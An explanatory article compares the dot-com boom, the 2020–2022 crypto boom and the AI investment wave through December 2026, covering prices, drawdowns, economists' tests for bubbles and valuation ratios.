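# The dot-com boom, the 2021 crypto boom and the AI investment wave compared

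## What happened in the three episodes?

In each of the three episodes, investors put very large sums into a new digital technology within a few years. During the dot-com boom, from about 1995 to 2002, they invested in internet and telecommunications companies. During the crypto boom, from 2020 to 2022, they bought crypto tokens (units of digital money or property that a network of computers records on a shared ledger) and invested in the companies that traded them. Since the AI investment wave began in late 2022, they have put money into companies that build artificial intelligence, the chips those companies use and the data centres that house the chips. Prices fell by more than three-quarters at the end of the dot-com boom, and Bitcoin, the largest crypto token, fell by about as much at the end of the crypto boom. AI shares reached a record on 6 October 2026, fell steeply, and were still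 volatile in early December 2026. Economists and investors disagree about whether AI shares are in a bubble.

### Prices, values and drawdowns

Most of the large sums in these stories are market values. A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, so a company with one billion shares at $20 each has a market value of $20 billion. Market values for tokens are calculated the same way. The calculation applies the latest price to every share, including the great majority that nobody sold that day. If a few thousand shares change hands at $15 instead of $20, the company's market value drops by $5 billion, even though those trades total well under a million dollars. Hathi and Cherian (2026), in *Nasdaq set to confirm correction as AI spending worries mount*, reported that the Nasdaq lost more than $2.5 trillion of market value in October 2026. That sum is not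 cash that left the market but how much more owners could have sold their shares for at the start of the month, provided they didn't all try to sell at once.

Fundamental value is a different thing: what an asset's expected future cash payments are worth today. Money that arrives later, or that may not arrive, is worth less than money in hand, so investors discount it. An investor who wants 10% a year for waiting and bearing the risk will pay $100 today for $110 due in a year. A share can pay out for decades, and then the calculation adds up all the years. If the yearly payment grows at a steady rate *g* and investors discount at a higher rate *r*, the whole sum shrinks to a short formula:

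fundamental value = next year's payment ÷ (*r* − *g*)

If the discount rate is 8% and expected growth is 3%, a share that will pay $5 next year is worth 5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03), or $100. If expected growth rises to 5%, the same share is worth 5 ÷ 0.03, or about $167. An increase of two percentage points in expected growth raises the value by two-thirds, and nobody can know the right growth rate in advance.

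A bubble is a period in which an asset's price rises well above its fundamental value. Suppose a share is worth $100 based on 3% growth, the most that investors have good reason to expect. If they pay $167, they have overpaid by $67, and the price can fall a long way once they notice. Bitcoin pays its holders nothing, so a valuation formula that relies on such payments can't be applied to it.

Young companies usually don't sell shares on a stock exchange. Instead, they raise venture capital, which is money from specialised funds in return for a stake. A fund that pays $10 million for a fifth of a company values the whole company at $50 million, and if the company fails, the fund loses its $10 million. The general public usually can't invest until the initial public offering, or IPO, when the company first sells shares on an exchange.

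Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, sold shares at $83 each in its IPO in November 2026. On 20 November, their second day of trading, the shares fell 8.5% to around $89 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens*, 2026), so they had closed at about $97 the day before. By 24 November they had dropped below $83 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound*, 2026). Investors who bought at the first day's close had lost more than 14% in three trading days, while those who bought at the offering price had lost very little.

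A drawdown is the percentage fall from a peak to a later low. A share that goes from $100 to $60 has had a drawdown of 40%. Getting back to the peak takes a larger percentage gain, because the climb starts from a smaller number. For a drawdown *d*, written as a fraction, the gain needed is *d* ÷ (1 − *d*). Recovering from a 10% fall takes a gain of about 11%, and after a 50% fall the price has to double. After a 78% fall, $22 of every $100 is left, so regaining the lost $78 takes a gain of about 355%.

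### The dot-com boom, 1995 to 2002

The World Wide Web appeared in 1991, and Mosaic, a browser released in 1993, made it accessible to people without technical training. By 1995 more than 40 million people were using the internet. Entrepreneurs and their bankers promised that shopping, news and much of business would move online, and that the first company to gather a large audience would be very hard to displace. "Get big fast" was a common motto. Telephone companies also promised that internet traffic would fill as much fibre-optic cable as they could lay.

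During the dot-com boom, anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in new internet companies such as Amazon, which held its IPO in 1997, and in established suppliers such as Cisco, whose equipment directs internet traffic. Telecoms companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing sold bonds as well as shares. Venture capital funds bought stakes in companies earlier and hoped to sell them after an IPO.

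Many histories date the start of the dot-com boom to 9 August 1995, when Netscape, a sixteen-month-old browser company, went public. It offered its shares at $28, and they closed that day at $58.25. The usual measure of the boom is the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange, where most US technology companies list their shares. The index rose from about 750 at the start of 1995 to 5,048.62 at the close on 10 March 2000, nearly seven times as high.

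Much of that rise came very late, with the index gaining 85.6% in 1999 alone. Shares in Qualcomm, a maker of mobile-phone technology, rose 2,619% that year. But more US shares fell than rose in 1999, as investors sold slower-growing companies to buy internet ones. At the peak, Nasdaq companies had a combined market value of more than $6 trillion.

The index then lost about a third of its value in five weeks. It ended 2000 at 2,471, less than half its peak, and reached its low of 1,114 on 9 October 2002, down 78% from the peak. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies from every industry, roughly halved over the same two and a half years.

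The dot-com crash began after the Nasdaq Composite peaked in March 2000. Pets.com, an online pet shop that became a byword for the period, sold shares to the public in February 2000 and closed that November. People often date the crash to 2001 because the events remembered outside the stock market happened that year. The United States was in recession from March to November 2001. Webvan, an online grocer and one of the best-known companies of the boom, closed in July, and the energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December after an accounting scandal. The Nasdaq did not close above its March 2000 level again until April 2015.

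### The crypto boom, 2020 to 2022, and Bitcoin since then

Bitcoin, the first widely used crypto token, dates from January 2009. Its inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, designed it so that people could pay one another without a bank. Thousands of computers keep copies of a ledger that records who owns what, and the software caps the number of bitcoins at 21 million. Ethereum, a network that started in 2015, added programs that run on its ledger and can lend, trade or issue tokens. Enthusiasts promised that these technologies would create a financial system without banks and online services that belonged to their users.

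Investors in the crypto boom mainly bought tokens, including Bitcoin, Ethereum's ether and thousands of smaller ones, on exchanges that never closed. These tokens often had no company behind them and gave holders no claim on anyone's profits. Many traders kept their spare cash in stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a fixed price, usually one US dollar. Investors could also buy stakes in crypto companies. Coinbase, a US crypto exchange, went public in April 2021 through a direct listing, in which existing owners sold shares and the company raised no new money. Venture capital funds invested in private companies such as FTX, a rival exchange that its investors valued at $32 billion in January 2022.

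Crypto had also boomed in 2017, when Bitcoin rose from about $1,000 to nearly $20,000, but it lost more than 80% of its price over the following year. Bitcoin began 2020 at about $7,200, fell below $5,000 in March in the panic at the start of the pandemic, and ended the year near $29,000. Its price was volatile even compared with technology shares. It passed $60,000 in spring 2021, fell below $30,000 in July, and then more than doubled to a peak of about $69,000 on 10 November. The total market value of all crypto tokens was about $3 trillion that month.

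Crypto prices fell for a year. TerraUSD, a large stablecoin, lost its link to the dollar in May 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Later that month Bitcoin fell to about $15,500, roughly 77% below its peak. The Nasdaq fell by almost the same percentage after 2000, but over 31 months. The market value of all tokens dropped to about $800 billion.

Bitcoin was back above its 2021 peak by March 2024, two months after US regulators allowed funds that hold it to trade on ordinary stock exchanges. It passed $100,000 that December. In October 2025 it set a record above $126,000, according to AFP's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). An investor who bought Bitcoin at its 2021 peak and held it recovered their money in under two and a half years, while one who bought the Nasdaq index in March 2000 had to wait fifteen.

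Bitcoin then fell again, and on 2 December 2026 its price was 53% below the record, according to Belov (2026) in *Bitcoin’s Four-Year Cycle*. The next day it dropped below $53,000 after US security agencies urged upgrades to the kind of encryption that protects crypto transactions, AFP reported. Its previous low for the year was a little over $55,000, according to the German-language report *Bitcoin rutscht Richtung Jahrestief ab* (2026).

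Bitcoin fell to $40,906.74 on Saturday 5 December, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week* (2026). This was about two-thirds below its record and about 40% below its November 2021 peak, so anyone who had bought at that peak and held was again at a loss. ABC News' *Why is bitcoin plunging?* (2026) reported that by 7 December the price had fallen 25% in five days and had touched its lowest level in nearly three years.

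### The AI investment wave, since November 2022

OpenAI, then a research company little known to the public, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot could write essays and computer code on request. OpenAI and its rivals later promised systems that would do a large share of office work and, in time, scientific research.

The first companies to profit were ones in which many investors already owned shares. Nvidia designs most of the chips on which AI models run. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are hyperscalers, companies that run the largest cloud data centres, and they soon began buying Nvidia's chips in enormous quantities. Newer companies later listed on the stock exchange, including CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents out access to them. The developers of the best-known models were harder to invest in. OpenAI and Anthropic raised money privately from venture capital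 funds, large technology companies and other big investors, and their valuations jumped from one deal to the next. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and at $500 billion a year later. Most of the public could not invest directly in Anthropic until its IPO in November 2026.

Technology shares had had a bad year and were near their low when ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. The Nasdaq Composite closed at 11,468 that day and fell to 10,213 on 28 December before beginning its rise. Nvidia, worth about $420 billion when ChatGPT appeared, passed $1 trillion in 2023, $4 trillion in July 2025 and $5 trillion that October.

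Stocks fell sharply several times on the way up. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that matched leading American ones at what looked like a far lower cost, and Nvidia lost 17%, or about $600 billion of market value, in one day. The Nasdaq Composite fell 24% from its December 2024 record to its low in April 2025, when investors were mainly worried about new US tariffs. It recovered within months.

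The falls of 2026 started well before the autumn. MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026) reports on corrections, or falls of at least 10% from a record, in the Nasdaq-100, a narrower index of large non-financial companies on the same exchange. One ended around the start of April, with the index 12% below its previous high, and another ended on 29 July, with the index down 11%. Asian markets with more of their weight in AI chips fell much further. South Korea's KOSPI index, more than half of which consisted of the memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, fell 44% in 40 days over the summer. China's STAR 50, an index of technology companies, lost 40% between July and October.

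American shares recovered from the July fall. On 6 October 2026 the Nasdaq Composite closed at a record 27,599.79 and the S&P 500 at a record 7,818.93, while Nvidia's market value approached $6 trillion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). The Nasdaq was at 2.7 times its December 2022 low. Nvidia was worth nearly as much as all Nasdaq companies combined had been in March 2000, though US consumer prices had roughly doubled since then.

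The decline that followed was uneven. By 2 November, the Nasdaq-100 was in its third correction of the year. Hathi and Cherian reported that the Nasdaq Composite traded more than 10% below its record on 5 November, as investors questioned how soon spending on data centres would produce profits. On 20 November, the Composite fell 5.28% to close at 22,617.73, 18% below its record. Xinhua reported that Nvidia fell 14% that day and stood more than 40% below its 6 October peak.

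Nvidia rose 31.48% on the next trading day, 23 November, after its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. A share that falls 40% and then gains 31.48% is still 21% below where it started, and Nvidia fell 5.86% the day after its gain.

The Nasdaq Composite had climbed to 24,800.05 by 1 December, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) described that day's session as a continued recovery. Selling resumed on Friday 4 December, when reports that OpenAI's revenue was running below its internal target helped push the index down 2.37% to 24,186.78 and Nvidia lost 7.81%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite was then 12% below its record, and the S&P 500, at 7,297.07, was about 7% below its own. The Nasdaq's autumn fall had so far been shallower than its fall in spring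 2025.

The fall had also been narrow. With an hour of trading left on 4 December, the S&P 500 was down 1.5%, but more of its shares had risen than fallen, according to the Associated Press report *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

### The three episodes side by side

The Nasdaq Composite can be used to measure both the dot-com boom and the AI wave, but it understates the swings in internet and AI shares because it also includes biotechnology companies, banks and retailers. By November 2000 most internet shares had lost 75% from their highs, while the index was down by less than half. On 20 November 2026 the index was 18% below its record, while Nvidia was down by more than 40%. Intel, another large chipmaker, had already lost 57% between its June record and 2 November, according to MarketWatch. Bitcoin is a single asset, so its 77% fall is not an average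 across different assets, and many smaller tokens lost far more.

| | Dot-com boom | Crypto boom | AI investment wave (to 4 December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices start to rise | 1995 | March 2020 | End of December 2022 |
| Peak | 10 March 2000: Nasdaq Composite at 5,048.62 | 10 November 2021: Bitcoin at about $69,000 | Highest so far on 6 October 2026: Nasdaq Composite at 27,599.79 |
| Low after the peak | 9 October 2002: 1,114 | November 2022: about $15,500 | Not yet known; the index closed at 22,617.73 on 20 November 2026 |
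| Main assets | Internet, telecoms and network-equipment shares; telecoms bonds | Bitcoin, ether and thousands of smaller tokens; stakes in crypto companies | Shares in chipmakers and hyperscalers; stakes in AI developers |
| Size at the peak | All Nasdaq companies: more than $6 trillion | All crypto tokens: about $3 trillion | Nvidia alone: nearly $6 trillion |
| Fall from the peak | 78% | About 77% | 18% at the close of 20 November, 12% at the close of 4 December |
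| Gain needed to undo it | About 355% | About 345% | 14% from the close of 4 December |

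## Can a bubble be recognised before it bursts?

Economists disagree about whether anyone can identify a bubble while prices are still rising. A crash makes the peak obvious, but until then investors can only estimate an asset's fundamental value, and careful estimates can differ widely. Eugene Fama, a University of Chicago economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, thinks the word "bubble" means little unless somebody can predict the end. Other economists have responded by tallying the outcomes of earlier booms and by testing whether a price is growing in a way that ordinary prices don't. Several have run such tests on AI shares, with conflicting results.

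### Fama's objection

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) uses the definition of a bubble from Fama's Nobel lecture, an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Most of the argument is about whether the decline is predictable. For Fama, a large rise followed by a large fall isn't enough to show a bubble, because unforeseeable bad news also makes prices plunge. He argued in WABE's *What's A Bubble?* that if a price were clearly too high, investors would stop buying and it would never get out of control.

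Fama's second objection is harder to answer. Nobody can show that a price is wrong without a model of what the price should be, so every test of the price is also a test of the model. Fama calls this the joint hypothesis problem, as he explained to Walker in *For Whom is the Market Efficient?*. The share in the earlier valuation example was worth $100 with 3% growth and $167 with 5%. If it sells for $167 and later drops to $100, the price chart can't show whether buyers were carried away or 5% was a sensible forecast that turned out to be wrong.

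Robert Shiller, who shared the prize with Fama, defines a bubble by how investors behave while it grows. In his preferred definition, given in *Speculative Asset Prices* (Shiller, 2014), news of rising prices makes people enthusiastic, and the enthusiasm spreads from person to person along with stories that might justify the rise. A bubble can meet this definition even if nobody can forecast its end. Shiller had warned about both the dot-com boom and the US housing boom, but this did not impress Fama, who told WABE that he would be convinced if Shiller predicted the next ten. Shiller thought he probably could if he lived long enough.

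Fama was joking, but he has a point about luck. Large bubbles are rare, many people predict crashes, and journalists remember those who were right. A correct prediction can also take a long time to come true. Shiller first drew attention to high US share prices in December 1996, and Greenwood and colleagues note that prices then doubled before they fell.

### What happened after prices doubled

Greenwood and colleagues looked for the predictability Fama demanded. They sorted US companies into 48 industries and, using share returns from 1926 to 2014, picked out every industry whose shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also used five-year returns to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump. That left 40 run-ups, from carmakers in 1928 to coal in 2008.

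They called it a crash if the industry then had a drawdown of 40% or more within two years. Of the 40 run-ups, 21 ended in a crash and 19 didn't. The chance of a crash for any industry in any two-year period was 14%, so a doubling had made one nearly four times as likely. Steeper rises were more dangerous still:

| Minimum rise over two years, both in total and relative to the market | Number of run-ups | Share that crashed within two years | Average return over the next two years, relative to the market |
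|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 3% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% |

The last column supports Fama's side of the argument. After a doubling, the average industry did no worse than the market over the next two years. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average, but the other 19 gained 46%. An investor who sold every industry as soon as it doubled would have avoided the crashes but missed those gains, and come out roughly even. Average returns did fall below the market's after the steepest rises, but the statistical evidence for that is weak because there were so few cases.

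Timing was a problem even in the industries that did crash. On average, they rose another 30% over six months before they peaked. Software and computer hardware shares both met the doubling test in March 1999. Software shares then gained another 59% over 11 months, and hardware shares gained another 113% over 17 months. By March 2001, both industries were about a third below their March 1999 level. An investor who bet against hardware shares in March 1999 could have lost more than the whole stake before the crash.

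Greenwood and colleagues found that the run-ups that crashed differed from those that carried on in several ways that investors could see at the time. In the run-ups that crashed, share prices had become more volatile over the previous year, more of the rise had come in the second of the two years, and newer companies had risen more than older ones. About 34% of companies had recently issued new shares, against 22% in the run-ups that survived. Prices were also higher relative to the accounting value of the companies' assets. The whole market tended to be more expensive too. Its CAPE, the price of a share index divided by its average inflation-adjusted profits over ten years, averaged 25 before the crashes and 19 otherwise.

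In these 40 cases, heavy trading, which many people associate with bubbles, was just as common in the booms that survived as in those that crashed. Sales growth was high in both groups and, if anything, slightly higher in the industries that crashed. Fast revenue growth therefore did not identify the safe booms, though it is the usual defence of high valuations in AI.

The forty cases are a small sample, and they aren't independent, since four are different parts of the dot-com boom and several more belong to the boom that ended in 1929. Testing eleven possible warning signs on so few cases will also turn up some that work by luck. Greenwood and colleagues corrected for this by allowing no more than a tenth of their findings to be false, and six signs passed. They also repeated the exercise on 107 run-ups in 31 other countries, of which 53 crashed. That result is less striking because the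 ordinary chance of a crash in the foreign data was already 24%.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You conclude in "Bubbles for Fama" that they have met Fama's standard, but they advise readers to treat the evidence with caution. They have a good case that crashes can be predicted. When used to predict returns, their warning signs helped investors who could wait two years or more but were almost useless over one year.

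The odds in the table can't be applied directly to the AI investment wave. They are for whole industries, and Nvidia, which rose far more than 150%, is one company. It is also harder to measure how much AI shares have risen relative to the market when they make up a large part of it.

### A test for explosive prices

A second group of economists looks at the price of a single asset and tests whether it is "explosive", which roughly means that its growth feeds on itself. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, set out the theory behind this. Split a price into two parts, the fundamental value and the bubble:

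price = fundamental value + bubble

The bubble part of a price pays no income, so people will hold it only if they expect to sell it for more later. It therefore has to grow, on average, at the rate of return they require. If they require 8% a year and think there is a 10% chance each year that the bubble part disappears, it has to grow by 20% in every year it survives, because 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08. If a fundamental value of $100 grows by 3% a year and a bubble of $10 grows by 20%, the total price rises by 4.5% in the first year and by almost 8% in the tenth. This rising growth rate is a pattern in the price data that statistical tests can look for.

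The standard way to look for the trace comes from Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, who published it in 2015 in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*. It begins with a regression, a calculation that finds the formula that best fits the data. Here the formula predicts each month's price from the month before:

this month's price = constant + *δ* × last month's price + recent price changes + random shock

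Economists usually use the logarithm of the price, or the price relative to dividends, because otherwise steady percentage growth can look explosive. They then estimate *δ*. If *δ* is below one, the price tends to return to its average. If it is one, the price wanders at random, with each month's shock added to the last, which is roughly how share prices behave in normal times. If *δ* is above one, the price moves away from its starting point at an increasing rate. With a *δ* of 1.02, a gap of 10 grows to about 20 in three years without further shocks.

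An estimate of *δ* always contains some error, so a value slightly above one doesn't prove that a price is explosive. The economists divide the estimate's distance from one by the likely size of the error to get a test statistic. They then simulate thousands of randomly wandering prices and find the level that the statistic exceeds only 5% of the time. A real price counts as explosive only if its statistic exceeds that level.

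For any given month, the economists run the regression on many windows of data that all end in that month but begin at different times, and they keep the largest statistic. With 400 months of data, the shortest window is about 40 months. An earlier version of the test, which Phillips published with Yangru Wu and Yu in 2011, always started from the first month of the data, so it could miss a boom in an asset that had boomed and crashed before. Bitcoin's price, for example, shot up in 2017 and then fell by more than 80%. In a window that includes both movements, the price seems to return to its average, which can hide the boom of 2021.

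Finally, the economists repeat these steps for each later month. They date the bubble's start to the first month in which the largest statistic exceeds the simulated level, and its end to the first later month in which the statistic drops back below that level. Each month's calculation uses only data that existed by then, so in principle anyone could run it in real time.

The 2011 version dated the start of the 1990s Nasdaq bubble to June 1995 and its end to September 2000. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) applied their own variant to the same index and got a start of April 1995 and the same end date. These start dates seem impressive at first sight, because Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, didn't ask his famous question about "irrational exuberance" until December 1996.

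The test identified a real boom but gave investors almost no information about when to sell. The Nasdaq Composite was still below 1,000 at the time of the signal in June 1995, and its lowest close after the crash was 1,114. Someone who sold on the signal would have missed a fivefold rise and never had a chance to buy back at the price they sold for. The test's end date, September 2000, was six months after the peak, and the index had already lost a third of its value by mid-April.

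Sarkar and Wells also tried their variant on crypto tokens. It dated the bubble in Bitcoin and ether to between January and June 2021. They argue that the 2011 version got the dates wrong because it assumes that random shocks stay about the same size over time, which is certainly not true of crypto. But their own end date is five months before Bitcoin's peak. It is also hard to know what to make of their finding no bubble in Dogecoin, a token that began as a joke and rose from less than one cent to more than 70 cents in the first five months of 2021.

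### The tests on AI shares

The papers on AI shares disagree even about whether the Nasdaq was in a bubble. In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) found a bubble in the index from December 2022 to January 2025, the last month of their data. They also found bubbles in all of the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla) except Apple. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), again reported clear signs of a bubble in most of the seven, concentrated in a few such as Nvidia. Sarkar and Wells found no bubble in the Nasdaq from 2020 to 2026.

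Sarkar and Wells studied daily prices from 2018 to 2026 for twelve companies: the Magnificent Seven, the chipmakers TSMC, Broadcom and Micron, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the software company Palantir. Unlike the 2011 test, their method allows the size of the shocks to change over time and uses separate cut-offs for the start and end of a bubble. To screen out brief spikes, they required the statistic to stay above the start cut-off for two calendar months, so a start date becomes known only two months later.

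The most prominent periods they flagged were these:

| Company | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 | March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 | September 2024 |
| TSMC | September 2025 | Still going when the data ended in 2026 |
| Alphabet | October 2025 | Still going when the data ended in 2026 |
| Micron | October 2025 | Still going when the data ended in 2026 |

Meta, Broadcom, Palantir and ASML had shorter or weaker episodes, and Apple, Microsoft and Amazon had no sustained episode. The 2011 test, by comparison, flagged eleven of the twelve companies in 2022–2026. It also flagged ten of the eleven it could be run on in 2018–2020, before most investors were thinking about AI. Sarkar and Wells reasonably regard that as implausible, so a stricter test was worthwhile.

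Even so, their results are less certain than they look in the table. They also give a second set of dates for Nvidia, January to August 2024. A randomly wandering price would exceed their cut-off about 10% of the time, so one or two false alarms among twelve companies would not be surprising. They also calculated a range of plausible values for each company's *δ* over 2022–2026, and for most of the twelve that range includes 1, the value for a price that isn't explosive. Only Micron's range lies entirely above 1.

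The method can also miss bubbles. When Sarkar and Wells tested it on simulated data to which they had added a bubble, it detected the start between 64% and 98% of the time, and did worst when the bubble began late. So the fact that it found no bubble in the Nasdaq is not strong evidence that there was none. The method also allows only one bubble per share. Because it had already flagged one for Nvidia in 2024, it could not have flagged a second before the shares fell by more than 40% in autumn 2026.

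A flagged period could end without a collapse in prices. Nvidia's market value first passed $4 trillion in July 2025, ten months after Sarkar and Wells say its bubble ended. By the test that Basele and colleagues used, the Nasdaq was still in a bubble when their data ended in January 2025. On 20 November 2026, after the worst of the autumn's falls so far, the index closed higher than at any point in the period they studied. This is evidence that the earlier prices were not far too high, unless today's are too high as well.

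### Explosive prices and explosive profits

Even a test that proves a price was explosive doesn't prove it was a bubble, because, as Wang and Chen point out, the fundamental value may have been explosive too. Nvidia is the obvious example. Its market value rose about fourteenfold between the release of ChatGPT and October 2026. Its quarterly revenue also rose about fourteenfold, from $5.9 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2022 to $81.6 billion, by Wang and Chen's figure, in the quarter that ended in April 2026. A test that uses only the share price can't distinguish a rise matched by revenue from a mania.

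One remedy is to run the same test on whatever is supposed to justify the price. Phillips, Wu and Yu did this for the 1990s Nasdaq and found that dividends were not explosive when prices were, which makes their case for a bubble much stronger. Wang and Chen suggest testing the price-to-sales ratio. Sarkar and Wells tested only share prices, so their results date rapid acceleration in prices but don't show whether the companies' prospects accelerated as well.

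A price that is high relative to current sales may still be a reasonable bet on a very uncertain technology, so testing profits or dividends alongside the price doesn't remove the joint hypothesis problem either. This test can't be applied to Bitcoin, which has no profits or dividends.

### Goldfarb and Kirsch's four conditions

In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland's business school looked at the technologies themselves instead of using price tests. They compared 88 technologies over 150 years, including some that had set off bubbles and others, equally important, that hadn't. Including the second group is a strength, because most histories of bubbles cover only bubbles, which makes it impossible to tell what was different about them.

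They found that four conditions made a bubble more likely. First, it is very uncertain how anyone will make money from the technology. Second, investors can buy "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on that one technology. Third, novices can invest. Fourth, the technology makes a good story that people can repeat without knowing much about it.

The dot-com boom had all four factors. In 1999 nobody knew whether companies could sell groceries or pet food online at a profit. Webvan and Pets.com were pure plays whose success depended on the answer, and inexperienced investors could buy their shares. The slogan "Get big fast" summed up the story. Goldfarb and Kirsch knew how the boom had ended when they wrote, so the good fit is only a weak test of their idea.

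The crypto boom is a fairer test because it came after the book was published. All four conditions held in 2021, just before the crash. Uncertainty was extreme, since people disagreed about whether a token was money, a kind of share or nothing of value. Tokens were purer plays than any company could be. Beginners could buy a few dollars' worth on a phone at any hour, and the promise of a financial system without banks was easy to repeat.

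The AI wave is a less clear case. There is uncertainty, since even people who expect AI to change the whole economy disagree about whether chipmakers, model developers or their customers will keep the profits. The story is at least as strong as the internet's. But for the first few years the public could buy few pure plays, because the hyperscalers all had large businesses that didn't depend on AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private. That changed as CoreWeave and others listed their shares, and Anthropic's IPO came in November 2026, a month after the Nasdaq's record. Netscape, the famous pure play of the dot-com boom, had gone public at the start of that boom.

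The presence of novice investors is the hardest condition to judge for AI. Plenty of them own AI shares, but many do so through index funds they would have bought anyway, and a lot of the money behind the wave came from large technology companies and professional funds. On a strict reading, AI met two of the conditions from the start, met a third more fully as time went on, and meets the fourth only in part. The framework's weakness is that it leaves a good deal to judgement, so somebody else could fairly score AI four out of four. It also gives no date, so it can suggest that a technology is prone to a bubble but not whether prices have already gone too far.

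### A verdict on AI from several methods

Wang and Chen try to combine most of these approaches. They divide the AI business into seven parts: chips, cloud computing, data centres and power, developers of large models, applications, AI agents and venture-backed start-ups. For each part, they would measure how much companies really depend on AI, estimate their fundamental value under several scenarios, test their prices for explosive growth, measure the hype around them, and check whether their spending on equipment can pay for itself. Each part would then get one of four labels: buildout, boom, bubble risk or fragile bubble.

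They conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see signs of a bubble mainly in highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits, speculative data-centre projects and assets whose value depends on productivity gains far in the future. They think the valuations of the largest listed suppliers, such as Nvidia, are much better supported because those companies already have large revenues and high profit margins.

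This is a sensible way to divide up the question, but it shouldn't count as separate evidence that AI is, or isn't, in a bubble. Wang and Chen say that they reviewed other people's work and wrote a plan for a study. They ran none of the tests they describe. They hypothesise that evidence of a bubble will be stronger in private valuations, application software and speculative data centres than in profitable infrastructure companies, and they conclude much the same, although no one had collected the data.

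Other people's tests don't support that division very well. Sarkar and Wells found some of their clearest signs of explosive prices in TSMC, Micron and Nvidia, all profitable suppliers of the kind that Wang and Chen consider best supported. That may be because those companies have daily share prices. A private company gets a new valuation only when it raises money or some of its shares change hands, which happens too rarely for a test that needs hundreds of prices. So the tests can't be run on most of the companies that Wang and Chen are most worried about.

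## How were the companies and tokens valued?

Most investors value a share by dividing its price by something the company produces, usually profit, and comparing the result with other companies or other years. In all three episodes, many of the assets people most wanted had no profit, so investors used substitutes such as page views, deposits or the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve.

### Profits, sales and prices

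The price-earnings ratio is a share's price divided by a year's profit per share. A share that costs $100 and earns $5 has a ratio of 20. The trailing ratio uses profit from the past twelve months. The forward ratio uses the profit analysts forecast for the next twelve months, so it is lower than the trailing ratio when they expect profits to grow.

The ratio can be derived from the valuation formula, in which a share is worth next year's payment divided by *r* − *g*, the discount rate minus the growth rate. Companies pay out only part of their profit and reinvest the rest. If *p* is the fraction paid out, then

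value ÷ next year's profit = *p* ÷ (*r* − *g*)

At a discount rate of 8%, a company that pays out 60% of its profit and grows 5% a year is worth 0.6 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05), or 20 times next year's profit. If it grows 3% a year, it is worth only 12 times next year's profit. A high ratio of price to profit therefore implies a forecast, usually about growth.

The formula breaks down when *g* reaches *r*, because the value becomes infinite. No company can grow that fast for ever, but some do for a decade. For these companies it is easier to ask what would have to happen for today's buyer to do well. Suppose a share earns $1, costs $100 and pays no dividends. A buyer who wants 10% a year needs it to be worth $259 in ten years. If investors by then pay 20 times earnings, as they might for a mature company, the share must earn about $13. Profits have to grow about 29% a year for ten years. In general,

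required growth = (1 + *r*) × (ratio today ÷ ratio in *n* years)^(1/*n*) − 1

*The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) examined half a century of US company profits and found that only about one in ten companies kept up growth of close to 20% a year for a decade.

Profits collapse in a recession, so the ratio of price to a single year's profits can rise sharply even though shares are cheap. CAPE avoids this by averaging ten years of profits, but it can make shares look too expensive when profits are growing fast. If they grow 8% a year after inflation, the ten-year average is 28% below the latest figure, and an index at 29 times its latest profits has a CAPE of 40.

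For companies without profits, investors often use the price-to-sales ratio, which is market value divided by yearly revenue. The two ratios are linked:

price-to-sales = price-earnings × profit margin

A company valued at 10 times sales with a 20% profit margin (the share of revenue left as profit) is valued at 50 times earnings. Scott McNealy, who ran the computer maker Sun Microsystems, mocked investors who had paid 10 times revenue for his company. He told *BusinessWeek* in 2002 that Sun would have had to hand over all its revenue for ten years to pay them back, with nothing left for staff, research or tax.

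### The ratios in 2000 and 2026

By most of these measures, US shares in 2026 were expensive but below the dot-com peak. The Next Web's *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not* put the CAPE of the S&P 500 at 38 to 40 in the first half of 2026. In 155 years of data, it had been higher only around the dot-com peak, reaching 44.19 in December 1999. The CAPE was probably higher on 6 October 2026 than in the first half of the year, because the index set its record that day and the ten-year average of profits changes slowly.

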